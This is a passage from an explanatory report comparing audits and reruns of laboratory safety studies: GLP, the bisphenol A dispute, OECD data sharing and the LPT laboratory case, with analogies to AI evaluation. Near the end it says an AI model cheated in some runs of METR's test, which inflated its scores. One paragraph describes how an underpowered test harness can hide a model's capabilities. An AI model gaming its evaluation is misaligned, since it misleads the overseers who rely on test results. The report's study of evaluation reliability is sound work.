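FDA uses its own laboratories more narrowly. If records raise doubts during a GLP inspection, inspectors can collect samples of the test article, the dose mixture or preserved tissue. A chemist can measure how much drug is in the feed, and a second pathologist can read the slides. Testing a leftover sample of IBT's naproxen feed could have shown what that batch contained, but not what the rats ate on other days.

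FDA also surveys drugs on the market. Recent surveys have looked for benzene, which causes cancer, and diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. These surveys test the product people are buying, so they can detect contamination that arose after approval. They don't repeat the animal studies or clinical trials behind the approval.

The National Toxicology Program, a federal research program, runs long animal studies, including two-year cancer studies in rodents. It chooses substances of public concern and doesn't need a submission from a sponsor. Its results can contradict a company's study, but the program tests substances to find out what they do, and it checks a particular laboratory's honesty at most as a side effect.

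### Rerun or audit

Cost and time favor auditing a long animal study over repeating it. To repeat a two-year rodent study, a laboratory has to house and feed hundreds of animals and then examine their tissues, while FDA's inspections of the three Chinese device laboratories lasted nine or ten days each. For a disinfectant, cost and time favor repeating the test. The bench test is so short that EPA inspectors could rarely arrange to watch one, and EPA took well over a year on average to complete and process its inspection reports on these laboratories. Most AI evaluations are closer to the bench test, although computing can be expensive.

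Rerunning a test and auditing its records also detect different problems. A rerun will miss fraud that happens to give the right answer. If IBT had made up a study showing that a harmless substance did not cause cancer, an honest laboratory repeating the study would have confirmed the result. An auditor might still have found gaps or contradictions in the file, and could have looked for them even if the product no longer existed.

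Unlike an audit, which uses the laboratory's records, a rerun requires a sample of the material, and it matters where that sample comes from. EPA sometimes bought disinfectants in shops or online, so the manufacturer could not prepare a special batch. Before a product goes on sale, the regulator usually has to take what the sponsor or laboratory provides. National AI institutes are in this position when they test unreleased models, and even after release they depend on the developer if it runs the model on its own computers.

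A disagreement is easier to interpret in an audit than in a rerun of the test. When IBT's report and its weighing sheets gave different averages for the same rats on the same day, one had to be wrong. A rerun uses different animals or a different bottle, so both results may be correct even if they differ. The regulator can narrow down the cause by testing a reserve sample from the original batch, having both laboratories use the same method, and repeating the test enough times to measure its ordinary variation. If the results still differ, the regulator can go back to the first laboratory's records.

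GAO recommended a cheaper check on competence, in which EPA would send laboratories disinfectants of known strength and see whether they got the right answers. But a laboratory that knows it is being checked may take special care, so a correct answer is little evidence of its honesty in paid work.

### When regulators retest

These cases suggest that regulators run tests themselves when the test is quick and the product is already on sale, as with disinfectant testing and FDA's drug surveys. When longer studies proved unreliable, regulators left companies to repeat them, as Syntex did with naproxen and Chemagro's successor did with its pesticides.

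The speed of a test explains more about whether the government runs it itself than whether the product is already on sale. Before 1982, the Beltsville laboratory also tested some disinfectants before registration, and in 1974 a manufacturer lengthened the soaking time on its proposed label to ten hours after its product failed. The National Toxicology Program is an exception because its tests are slow, but it investigates substances and doesn't retest sponsors' submissions.

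Even when a test is quick and a sample is easy to obtain, the government may not retest a product. FDA has told device makers to repeat or justify doubtful studies of products it had already cleared, and some of those tests, such as the one that checks whether a device kills cells in a dish, are short. EPA twice stopped routinely testing disinfectants on the market, although it could test them quickly. It started again in 1991 only after GAO had reported to Congress that nobody knew whether the disinfectants worked. A handful of American programs can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that quick tests and easily obtained samples make retesting practical, and that whether it continues depends on money and outside pressure.

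## Bisphenol A: sound records and disputed science

Auditing or repeating a test can't settle a dispute about whether it was the right test. Scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about how to test bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers use to make hard plastic and the resins that line food cans. Traces get into food, and 93 percent of Americans aged six and older have detectable amounts in their urine, according to *Advancing human health risk assessment*. BPA weakly mimics the hormone estrogen, so researchers worry that even small doses could disturb development before birth or in infancy.

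### A few large studies and hundreds of small ones

In a 2008 draft assessment, FDA declared BPA safe at the levels people were consuming, as the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had already done. Both agencies gave most weight to a few industry-funded GLP studies. They said they would consider all available data, but *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies* argues that, under their guidelines, they excluded nearly 1,000 other studies for not following GLP.

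RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina, ran two of the GLP studies with funding from the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. Tyl, who directed both, describes them in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). The researchers fed BPA to three generations of rats and two of mice, with 30 rats or 28 mice of each sex per dose group in each generation. The mice received one of six doses, from 3 micrograms to 600 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Tyl found no effects at 5 milligrams or below and liver changes at about 50. Even the highest dose did not harm the adult mice's reproductive organs or fertility.

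University laboratories reported effects at much lower doses. Frederick vom Saal's laboratory at the University of Missouri found enlarged prostates in male mice whose mothers had swallowed 2 or 20 micrograms per kilogram a day during pregnancy. Vom Saal's groups had only six or seven males each, and Tyl's mice showed no such effect at 250 times the larger dose. Other small studies reported early puberty, changes in the mammary glands and altered behavior. The National Toxicology Program had essentially the same literature as FDA and expressed "some concern" about effects on the prostate, the brain and behavior.

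### The case against using GLP to choose studies

Vom Saal and 35 other scientists objected to the agencies' selection. In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) wrote that GLP "specifies nothing about the quality of the research design" or about whether the methods are sensitive or up to date. Government-funded academic work, by contrast, has to pass checks by experts who assess the methods before the money is awarded, referees who assess the paper, and other laboratories that try to repeat the result. Myers and colleagues wanted to keep GLP for industry studies but stop agencies from treating it as proof of better science.

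They also argued that all four main industry-funded GLP studies of BPA were too flawed to use. Some of their complaints were about the animals' sensitivity to estrogen, and others were about what the laboratories measured and how well they measured it.

### Could the animals respond?

According to Myers and colleagues, Tyl's rats belonged to a strain that shows the kinds of effects she was looking for only when given at least 50 micrograms per kilogram a day of ethinylestradiol, an estrogen used in contraceptive pills. A woman on the pill takes less than a hundredth of that dose. Tyl replied that the National Toxicology Program had detected estrogenic effects in similar rats, and that sensitivity varies so much between tissues that no strain is more sensitive overall.

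The two sides also disagreed about positive controls. A positive control is a group of animals given a substance known to cause the effect, to show whether the test can detect it. Two of the four GLP studies were attempts to repeat vom Saal's prostate result in mice, with the synthetic estrogen diethylstilbestrol (DES) as the positive control. Neither BPA nor DES had any effect. An expert panel working for the National Toxicology Program concluded that the experiments had failed, and Myers and colleagues later concluded the same.

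Tyl answered that vom Saal himself had recommended the dose of DES, and that nobody had replicated the reported effect of such a low oral dose on the prostate. Myers and colleagues cited an independent replication of the prostate effects of estrogenic chemicals. If Tyl is right, the control failed because the earlier DES finding was wrong, and the BPA finding might be wrong too. Her critics' explanation is that the mice or the methods were not sensitive enough. Perfect records would be consistent with either explanation.

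The positive control in Tyl's own mouse study worked. Females given estradiol, a natural estrogen, reached puberty at 20.6 days, compared with 25.5 days for untreated mice. Myers and colleagues objected that the estradiol dose, about 100 micrograms per kilogram a day, was too high. In many tests, BPA is about a thousand times weaker than estradiol, so a test that needs 100 micrograms of estradiol to show an effect might need 100 milligrams of BPA.

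Tyl replied that she had chosen a dose that produced the full range of effects, and that a tenth of that dose had increased uterine weight in young females. But by the same thousandfold ratio, even that dose corresponds to about 10 milligrams of BPA per kilogram, while people typically take in less than half a microgram. Her control showed that the mice responded to estrogen, but not that the study could have detected a subtle effect of BPA at everyday doses.

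She did have a biological reason to doubt that such an effect exists. The gut and liver inactivate more than 95 percent of swallowed BPA before it enters the general circulation. In many of the studies her critics cited, researchers injected BPA or implanted it under the skin, which bypasses this step.

### What the studies measured

Tyl's team weighed organs, examined tissue under a microscope and recorded milestones such as the age of puberty. Myers and colleagues complained that these methods were already established by the 1950s. They described an experiment in which prostate tissue from animals exposed to low doses of BPA before birth looked normal with the usual stain but abnormal with antibodies that pick out a particular type of cell. A laboratory that used only the usual stain could have kept complete and honest records and still missed the abnormality.

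Tyl defended the older measurements because scientists know how they relate to harm. New measurements enter official test guidelines, the agreed methods for each type of study, only after laboratories have shown that they work. She argued that academic studies often found early changes without following the animals to see whether disease developed, whereas hers looked for the eventual harm and did not find it. Her argument is good for fertility, which she studied over several generations, but weak for behavior, which her staff only observed during daily care. For behavior she had to rely on a study funded by the Japanese government that included standard behavioral tests and found no effects at doses up to 200 micrograms per kilogram a day.

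Her larger groups were an advantage. The uncertainty in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of animals, so, other things being equal, an average from 28 mice is twice as precise as one from seven. With only seven mice, a few unusually large prostates can create an apparent effect by chance. But more mice don't help if the stain misses the damage or the strain doesn't respond.

### The heavy prostates

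One complaint was about the quality of the dissections. The prostates of Tyl's untreated mice weighed more than 70 milligrams on average, compared with about 40 in other laboratories. Myers and colleagues suspected that her staff had cut out neighboring tissue along with the gland. If so, the extra tissue could have hidden any effect of BPA.

Tyl answered that prostates grow with age and that her mice were older, at 16 to 19 weeks. She called their weights "well within the weight range" of other published studies. Her own table of those studies only weakly supports this. The only heavier prostates in it came from mice 77 weeks old, and mice of her strain at 16 to 17 weeks averaged about 46 milligrams. She also reported that the preserved tissue and slides contained no extraneous tissue. An independent pathologist could check this in the archived specimens, so an audit could help resolve this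 complaint, but not the argument about which strain or stain to use.

### What checkable data are worth

The industry's trade associations defended GLP on the grounds that outsiders can verify the results. Becker, Janus and three colleagues, who worked for associations representing makers of chemicals, pesticides, oil, soap and groceries, made this case in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (2009). They pointed out that journal referees normally see a summary of an experiment, not the laboratory's records, whereas a regulator can obtain all the raw data from a GLP study, recalculate the results and reach its own conclusion. They agreed that GLP should not be the sole criterion for accepting a study but thought it justified giving a study more weight.

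They were right that data in journal articles can be hard to verify. A regulator that doubts the average weight of seven prostates in an article may have no way to trace the figure to a weighing sheet. Peer review can also miss fraud. Tyl cited a widely discussed paper on hormone-disrupting chemicals whose data turned out to be fabricated. Other laboratories could not repeat the result, which led to the paper's retraction.

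But Becker and colleagues also credited GLP studies with using relevant, well-understood methods. Those advantages come from the test guideline and its validation, not from GLP. Myers, vom Saal and colleagues replied in *Good Laboratory Practices* (2009) that they had never challenged GLP's original purpose of reducing fraud. The trade associations, in turn, said in *Good Laboratory Practices* (Becker, Janus and colleagues, 2010) that academics should make their data more freely available. That would give regulators some of the benefits of GLP without excluding academic studies.

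### CLARITY-BPA

In 2010 FDA, the National Toxicology Program and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences set up CLARITY-BPA, a joint program with university researchers. FDA's toxicology center ran the core study, a two-year GLP study of rats with standard measurements. According to EFSA's *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, the center also supplied animals and tissues to university researchers, who looked for effects that standard studies don't measure. The researchers did not know which dose each animal had received. Differences in supplier, feed or dose could not explain any effect they found that the core study missed.

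The core study also corrected a possible weakness in earlier feeding studies. Little BPA passes into rats' milk, so pups whose mothers ate it probably received very little before weaning. As *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* explains, FDA's staff gave BPA directly to the pups by stomach tube. They also monitored the cages and other housing materials for contamination.

According to *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A*, the 2018 draft core report found no clear harm from BPA, but it did find a possible link between the highest dose, 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day, and lesions in the females' reproductive tract and the males' pituitary gland. The university results were mixed. One group concluded that BPA could increase the risk of prostate cancer in old age, while another found no significant change in the makeup of the immune cells.

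Scientists still disagree about how to interpret the program. *Scientific discrepancies in European regulatory proposals on endocrine disruptors* stresses that the core study found no consistent effects at low doses, although ethinylestradiol, the positive control, had clear effects. The control result is good evidence that the rats could respond to estrogen. The university studies matter because the core study can't rule out effects it didn't measure. But researchers who make a hundred comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold should expect about five apparent effects even if BPA does nothing. Isolated findings therefore still need repeating, despite the shared design.

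### A limit 20,000 times lower

EFSA took CLARITY-BPA into account when it reassessed BPA. In April 2023, it cut the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can safely consume every day for life, from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight (EFSA, 2023). It estimated that people were consuming 100 to 1,000 times the new limit and called this a health concern for all age groups.

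EFSA based the limit on changes in the immune systems of mice. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) questioned whether those changes were harmful and whether they were relevant to people. It calculated a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times EFSA's (BeverageDaily, *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’*, 2023). The European Medicines Agency made largely the same objections and, according to Medical Xpress (2023), said it could not reach agreement with EFSA. Dozens of scientists later defended EFSA in a journal article.

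EFSA estimates consumption at 20 to 200 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, far above its own limit but no higher than the German one. Whether an ordinary European diet contains too much BPA therefore depends largely on which changes in animals an agency treats as harm, and the two agencies could disagree about that even if both accepted every entry in the mouse studies' records.

In December 2024, the European Commission adopted a ban on most uses of BPA in food packaging and other food contact materials. The ban began to apply on July 20, 2026, after an 18-month transition. The United States still allows BPA in most food packaging, and FDA reaffirmed in 2014 that current levels were safe. FDA withdrew its approval of BPA coatings for infant formula packaging because manufacturers had stopped using them, not on safety grounds, according to Food Safety Magazine's *BPA No Longer Authorized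 for Use in Infant Formula Packaging*. A bill introduced in Congress would ban BPA from food packaging, Rachal (2026) reported in June in *Bill in Congress targets ‘forever chemicals’ in food packaging*. Regulators elsewhere in North America, in Australia and in Asia have also concluded that current dietary exposure poses no significant risk, according to *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights*.

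### Sponsors and the study's conclusions

The critics also thought that funding had affected the results. In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) wrote that more than 200 government-funded animal studies had found significant effects at low doses, while no industry-funded study had. This pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it has more than one possible cause. A sponsor may prefer methods that are unlikely to find harm. Universities may also leave negative results unpublished, as Tyl pointed out, whereas a GLP report must include all of a study's data. The Japanese study shows that public funding doesn't always lead to a finding of harm.

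A sponsor can also influence how a laboratory interprets its results. A position paper from the OECD's GLP working group (OECD, 2020) describes ways a sponsor might affect a study and what the laboratory should do about each. For example, sponsors often comment on a draft report before the study director signs it. The paper recommends keeping the drafts and correspondence, and having quality assurance staff audit the report after the director has dealt with the comments. An inspector could then see whether "liver damage" became "minor liver changes" at the sponsor's request. A laboratory can also set a deadline for comments, so a sponsor can't delay an unwelcome report indefinitely.

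The paper also covers sponsors who supply their own staff, review the pathologist's slides or take over quality assurance. If a sponsor stops a study early or asks to change its status from GLP to non-GLP, the laboratory should keep the sponsor's explanation and note the change on the master schedule. The paper says laboratories should not normally reopen a finished report just because the sponsor wants to reanalyze the data.

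The OECD acknowledges that the GLP principles and existing guidance do not deal sufficiently with sponsors' influence. Its recommendations would make written pressure easier to detect, but a study director who wants repeat business may soften a conclusion without being asked. The OECD paper's scenarios don't include a sponsor who chooses an insensitive strain or leaves an important measurement out of the original plan. The laboratory could follow such a plan exactly, without any email in the file showing improper influence.

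### Beyond an auditor's certificate

A clean audit of Tyl's mouse study would make its reported doses and weights more credible, but toxicologists would still have to judge whether the strain was sensitive enough and whether the team had measured the right things. According to OECD answers to common questions, laboratories need not follow GLP even when validating a measuring method, unless national rules require it, but they should keep the validation data.

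AI evaluators face a similar problem with elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do. Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a computer network, but gives it no way to run code and stops it after ten steps. The model fails all 50 tasks, the archive contains all 50 transcripts, and the system card correctly reports no successes. An auditor would find the records in order even if the model could complete 20 of the tasks with ordinary tools and more steps. Someone skilled at elicitation would have to review the test itself. The developer could also use a positive control, by running the same harness on another model known to be capable of some of the tasks. If that model also failed, the harness would probably be at fault. If it succeeded, the harness could still miss abilities that are harder to draw out, just as Tyl's estradiol group could not show that her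 study would have detected a subtle effect of BPA.

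## The OECD system for accepting other countries' chemical safety data

Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system, OECD members have had a legal duty since 1981 to accept chemical safety data from a laboratory in another member country if it tested the chemical by an agreed method and under GLP. Regulators can still disagree about what a study shows, as European agencies did over BPA. Manufacturers don't have to pay to repeat the same rat study for every market, and fewer rats are killed.

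The regulator that receives a study has usually never visited the laboratory. It relies on another government's inspectors, and much of the system is designed to make those inspectors trustworthy.

### The Decision of 1981

The OECD Council, on which every member government sits, adopted the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* on May 12, 1981. The preamble cites the cost of testing, the shortage of laboratories and specialists, and the advantages for trade. Under the central clause, which is legally binding, data from tests done in a member country in accordance with OECD Test Guidelines and the OECD's principles of GLP "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment" and for other uses related to protecting people and the environment. A separate part of the Decision only recommends that members use the guidelines and GLP in their own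 testing.

The duty is to accept data "for purposes of assessment", so a regulator must treat the study as evidence but doesn't have to agree with the conclusions of the sponsor or of the country where the laboratory did the work. Two regulators could use the same liver weight data and set safety limits that differ by a factor of ten.

Each country also decides which studies it requires. A regulator that has accepted a ninety-day rat study can still withhold approval until the company submits a two-year cancer study. But it can't make the company repeat the ninety-day study just because a foreign laboratory did it.

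### Agreed methods

The Test Guidelines contain more than 160 methods, which cover a chemical's physical properties, its effects on health and the environment, how it breaks down or accumulates, and the residues that pesticides leave. The guideline for a ninety-day feeding study in rats, for example, calls for at least ten animals of each sex in each group, and normally at least three doses and an untreated control group. It also lists what the laboratory should measure. Without agreed methods, a regulator could reject an honest foreign study because it used too few rats or left out a blood test.

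A new guideline usually begins with a proposal from a member country. Officials from each member, called national coordinators, decide whether to work on it. To validate the method, several laboratories then typically test the same coded chemicals and check whether their results agree with each other and with what scientists already know about the chemicals. Experts comment on drafts, and the coordinators try to reach consensus on a final text. The OECD Council approved every change until April 2018, when it gave that power to the OECD's chemicals committee because the guidelines are purely technical.

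The OECD has changed the collection almost every year. In December 2001, for instance, it deleted the guideline for the traditional test of the dose that kills half the animals. It also updated three guidelines that could replace that test and use far fewer animals.

Validation makes results comparable between laboratories but delays new methods. Regulators may use a university study with a newer, more sensitive measurement, but the Decision doesn't require them to accept it until the method is in a guideline. This favors the older measurements that Tyl defended in the BPA dispute and her critics considered outdated.

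### National inspectors

In 1981 the members promised to accept data produced under GLP but did not settle who would check that a laboratory had followed it. They adopted a nonbinding recommendation on such checks in 1983 and a partly binding act in October 1989. The OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995) includes the 1989 act and its updated annexes.

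Under the act, each country that tests chemicals under GLP must inspect laboratories, audit studies and name a monitoring authority to do this work. It must also require laboratories to declare, where applicable, that a study followed GLP. Other members must then recognize the country's assurance that its laboratories' data meet the standard, provided that it also shares information with them. A Government of Canada document explains that this narrowed the original duty, so that members now have to accept data only from countries that have set up a monitoring authority.

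The annexes recommend that inspectors have scientific training and practical experience, and no financial interest in the laboratories, the studies or their sponsors. A country can have more than one authority. FDA and EPA both inspect laboratories in the United States, while Germany leaves inspections to its federal states. When inspectors find serious faults, the authority can describe them in a formal statement, remove the laboratory from the national program, go to court or recommend that a regulator reject a study.

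By the end of March each year, the authorities send one another lists of the laboratories they have inspected. Each entry gives the laboratory's name and location, the date and type of inspection, the kinds of tests the laboratory does, and its status, which is "in compliance", "not in compliance" or "pending". An authority has to explain "pending" because countries use the word differently. The lists should also identify any study that a regulator has rejected after an audit found serious faults. Companies often submit one study to several countries at once, so the OECD advises authorities to share such findings quickly instead of waiting for the annual list.

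A laboratory's GLP status applies only to the kinds of tests listed for it. Germany's register, BfR's *Verzeichnis GLP Prüfeinrichtungen/Prüfstandorte, Deutschland* (2026), lists BASF's toxicology laboratory in Ludwigshafen under seven categories of work and a Bayer laboratory in Frankfurt under only one, environmental toxicity. A regulator who received a ninety-day rat study from the Bayer laboratory would have reason to question whether the laboratory's GLP status covered it.

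A dispute in Bavaria shows how a warning about a laboratory is supposed to reach the OECD. In 2020 a laboratory applied to the state authority, which treated the request as a first application for GLP status. Before comparing any report with its raw data, the authority noticed that the laboratory's master schedule, a list of its studies, already labeled several finished ones as GLP. According to a court decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2021), the state's legal database, the authority planned to report all of the laboratory's finished GLP studies as noncompliant to a federal office in Berlin, which would forward the report to the OECD. The laboratory challenged the plan.

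### Evaluating the inspectors

A government could run a lenient inspection program to help its laboratories win foreign customers. To guard against this, the OECD periodically sends experts from other countries to evaluate each national program on site. The experts review the program's procedures and watch its inspectors at work in a laboratory.

OECD membership alone does not make a country's data acceptable everywhere. The OECD explains in its account of how countries join the system that other members don't have to accept data from a country whose monitoring program has not been evaluated. Most members' programs have been evaluated, but some have not. The duty to accept data also covers only the types of product that a country's program monitors. If the program leaves out cosmetics, other countries may refuse cosmetics studies from that country.

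These evaluations can show that inspectors are competent, but they provide only indirect evidence about any one study. The experts watch the inspectors at one or two laboratories, the inspectors audit a few studies at each laboratory, and each audit covers only a sample of the study's records. The experts are therefore unlikely to see a particular false entry, such as a rat's weight that a technician invented.

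### Countries outside the OECD

The OECD opened the system in 1997 to nonmembers, which join in two stages. A country first becomes a *provisional adherent*. It must accept data from OECD countries and full adherents, but those countries don't yet have to accept data from its laboratories. Meanwhile, it builds an inspection program, sends staff to OECD training courses and observes evaluations in other countries. When the program is ready, three experts visit and report to the OECD's working group on GLP. If the group is satisfied, the Council can invite the country to become a *full adherent*, with the same rights and duties as a member.

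The full adherents are Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Together with the OECD's 38 members, they make 45 countries. Not all of them have programs that others must recognize for every product. In 2021, for instance, Argentina's full status applied only to industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (disinfectants, preservatives and similar products), according to the OECD.

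China is not a full adherent to MAD, so MAD does not require members to accept data from its laboratories. An article on the legal news site JD Supra, written when the OECD had 34 members, described China as in talks to join. In 2017 the trade publication ChemLinked's *China Pesticide Registration* reported that China would end its one-sided acceptance of foreign GLP data on pesticides. Provisional adherence would have put China in a similar position, because it would have had to accept foreign data without any right to have its own accepted.

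Regulators can still choose to use Chinese studies, and some monitoring authorities inspect laboratories abroad. FDA sent its own inspectors to the three Chinese device-testing laboratories whose data it later rejected. If China had belonged to the OECD system, FDA would probably still have rejected the data, because the OECD's list of products a program can cover does not include medical devices. For the same reason, FDA could warn device makers about unreliable data from laboratories in India, a full adherent to the system, without breaking its promise to accept Indian data on chemicals.

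### One rat study, from India to the Netherlands

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a new weedkiller in the Netherlands and hires a laboratory in India to do the ninety-day rat study. Before the study begins, the manufacturer checks that India's Good Laboratory Practice program covers pesticides and that inspectors have found the laboratory in compliance for toxicity studies. The study director signs a protocol that cites the OECD guideline, and the laboratory carries out the study. The manufacturer receives the final report, and the raw data and tissue slides stay in the laboratory's archive in India.

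The manufacturer adds the report to a dossier of other studies and published research, along with its own assessment of what they show. Suppose the Dutch pesticide regulator, Ctgb, leads the European review. Its toxicologists check the laboratory's status and whether the study followed the guideline. They can't reject the study just because it was done in India. If the manufacturer dismisses enlarged livers in the middle-dose rats as harmless, Ctgb may judge them harmful and propose a lower safe dose.

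The Dutch draft then goes to EFSA for public consultation and review by experts from other countries. The European Commission proposes a decision and the member states vote on it. If they approve the substance, each country still has to authorize the products that contain it. *Procedure and outcome of the draft Renewal Assessment Report on glyphosate* (Assessment Group on Glyphosate, 2021) describes these steps for the weedkiller glyphosate. Four countries wrote the glyphosate draft, which ran to 11,000 pages. Drafts for other pesticides are usually under 5,000 pages, but even then reviewers spend little of their time on any single rat study.

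Suppose a Dutch toxicologist notices that the rats' weights rise in nearly straight lines, as the guinea pigs' did at CCIC Huatongwei. MAD gives her no right to enter the Indian laboratory, but Ctgb can ask the Indian authority for a study audit. Indian inspectors would carry out the audit, which Dutch inspectors may attend, and send their findings to the Netherlands. If the Indian inspectors find serious faults, they should consider warning other countries. Under OECD guidance, requests for study audits are expected only "on rare occasions" and for good reason.

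Brazil might be reviewing the same report in the meantime. The guidance covers sharing inspectors' findings, so Brazilian officials could go on relying on the study without knowing that the Dutch doubted it. No single regulator automatically receives all of the laboratory's reports. Ctgb could compare the rats' weights with those in other studies submitted to it, but it would not find the match if the laboratory had copied the weights from a study that went only to Brazil.

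### What the system saves

The usual estimate that MAD saves about €309 million a year comes from OECD's 2019 report *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. The report covers OECD's whole chemical safety program, which also includes shared document formats and computer models that predict toxicity.

| Source of savings or costs | € million a year |
|---|---|
| Pesticide tests not repeated | 206.9 |
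| Biocide tests not repeated | 61.3 |
| Less testing of new industrial chemicals | 44.7 |
| Shared formats for pesticide dossiers and reviews | 4.2 |
| Less testing of existing industrial chemicals | 0.8 |
| **Total savings** | **317.9** |
| Cost of the program | −8.4 |
| **Net savings** | **309.5** |

*OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a case study on the website of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, puts the costs at €8.835 million, compared with €8.354 million in the OECD report. Its net savings figure is therefore €309.035 million. The case study does not explain the difference.

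The pesticide figure accounts for about two-thirds of the total. The OECD assumed that companies introduce 11 new pesticides a year, that testing each one costs €21.5 million, and that companies sell each in an average of 3.5 regions of the world. It also assumed that, without common rules, regulators in each additional region would make companies repeat 35 percent of the tests. The saving is therefore

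11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €206.9 million

The 35 percent figure is the weakest part of the calculation, because it comes from a survey of companies that benefit from the system, and nobody has observed how many tests regulators would demand again without it. If they would have demanded only 20 percent again, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €118 million. The OECD considers its assumption conservative, since regulators would be unlikely to accept 65 percent of the data from studies that used different methods. The total also leaves out the saving from not repeating tests of medicines, which could be large.

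The cost figures also leave out national inspectors and the laboratories' spending on GLP, covering only the OECD's staff and the time and travel of national delegates. Countries would probably pay for much of the omitted work even without MAD, but an estimate of the cost of making foreign data trustworthy would have to include some of it.

The OECD often credits the entire €309 million to MAD, which is only slightly inaccurate. In the report's breakdown, avoiding repeat tests of pesticides, biocides and new industrial chemicals saves about €308 million before costs. The program as a whole also spares about 32,700 animals a year in tests of new industrial chemicals, but the OECD did not count those spared in pesticide and biocide testing.

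The calculation counts every repeated test as waste. But a different laboratory would have run some of those tests, and such reruns can expose a false result that an audit misses. A company that tests once saves money, but regulators in 45 countries may then depend on one set of records.

### The LPT laboratory

LPT (Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology) was a German contract laboratory with GLP status and sites in Hamburg and at Mienenbüttel, just outside the city. In 2019 two groups that oppose animal experiments, SOKO Tierschutz and Cruelty Free International, investigated it undercover. Someone working at the laboratory secretly photographed and filmed the treatment of monkeys, dogs and cats. That October, Williams reported in *German Lab Faces Criminal Charges After Undercover Investigation* that the case had reached a state prosecutor.

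The investigation also led to allegations of falsified data. According to a report from the environmental group Global 2000 (2020), the undercover activist described a manipulated drug study, and former employees then spoke of GLP violations going back to 2005. A German television program broadcast the fraud allegations in October 2019. Global 2000's account is not neutral, because the group campaigns against glyphosate, which the laboratory had tested. But if the former employees were right, Germany's inspection system failed to stop the falsification for about fourteen years.

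LPT's studies had also gone to European regulators. BfR's *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (February 11, 2020) says that the European review of glyphosate included 24 of them, alongside more than 900 other studies and publications. Most of the 24 dealt with short-term poisoning or irritation of the skin and eyes. Three tested whether glyphosate causes mutations, and none was a long-term cancer study. BfR saw no reason to change its assessment, but promised to follow the investigation. It also said that GLP made falsification possible only with "high effort and criminal energy". Smith's months of work on IBT's false mouse data support the claim about effort, but the photocopied pages at CCIC Huatongwei suggest that falsification can also be easy.

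BfR could not investigate the laboratory because the German states are responsible for GLP inspections. Regulators in other countries were even further removed from the inspections. Ctgb was one of four national agencies preparing the next review of glyphosate, and its *meeting AGG with German institues* (2023) includes emails between one of its officials and a German colleague. On February 13, 2020, in a message mainly about arranging a meeting, the official wrote that Ctgb had seen a campaign group's press release about a fraudulent GLP laboratory, and asked, "Is there any truth in that?" The colleague replied the next morning that the state of Lower Saxony was still investigating, and that the overall assessment was not compromised because the studies in question were acute tests.

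The official was asking almost four months after the television broadcast. This one exchange of emails suggests that any formal warning from Germany had not reached the people who were about to review the studies. It doesn't prove that Germany had failed to warn other countries formally, because formal warnings go between monitoring authorities and Ctgb is a receiving authority.

In March the four agencies published a short statement, Assessment Group on Glyphosate's *AGG about fraud suspicion* (2020). They said they would reject LPT's studies if investigators proved fraud or if serious doubts arose about the laboratory's procedures, but so far there was "only a suspicion". The statement doesn't mention asking Germany for a study audit. The threat to reject all the studies resembles what FDA later did with the three Chinese laboratories. But FDA had inspected those laboratories and analyzed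 their data itself, while the four agencies were waiting for the German authorities.

The district authority withdrew the license for the Mienenbüttel site, which was under suspicion of violating animal welfare rules. The Hamburg site also closed but reopened about half a year later after a court ruling, according to Cruelty Free International's *LPT laboratory allowed to reopen*. A closure over the treatment of animals doesn't show whether the data were true, nor does a permit to reopen. The fraud allegations remained unproven as of the statements from early 2020.

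Regulators could wait because many other studies of glyphosate existed. A new pesticide may have only one two-year rat study, and MAD discourages companies from doing another. If the laboratory's home inspectors missed a fraud in that study, every country could accept it. AI institutes could make the same mistake if they relied on a single evaluation by one institute. In the LPT case, the people who raised the alarm had worked at the laboratory. A way for technicians to report falsification directly to other countries' regulators would address this weakness better than another yearly list of inspected laboratories.

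### GLP and accreditation

Laboratories can also apply for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation bodies recognize one another's work across borders, but a 2016 OECD position paper comparing accreditation with GLP concluded that accreditation can't replace GLP for the safety studies that regulators require.

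The standard suits a laboratory that repeats the same tests, such as measuring pesticides in drinking water. Assessors check whether its staff are competent, its methods work, its instruments are calibrated, and it knows how uncertain its results are. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency tests, in which an organizer sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers.

GLP is designed for whole studies, which may last for years and involve many kinds of work. Its rules let an outsider reconstruct what happened in each study. An accredited laboratory might precisely analyze a blood sample labeled "rat 14", but accreditation of its blood test would not show whether the technician took the blood from the right rat, or whether the final report left out the rats that died.

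The two systems can overlap. In Canada and Australia, the national accreditation body also runs the GLP monitoring program, and a laboratory that analyzes samples for a safety study may have both accreditation and GLP status.

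## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, examined as a laboratory study would be

An outsider who wanted to reconstruct an AI evaluation from its records, as GLP allows for a rat study, could start with METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) published a short account of the test on June 26, with three estimates of the model's ability. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

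### The 50 percent time horizon

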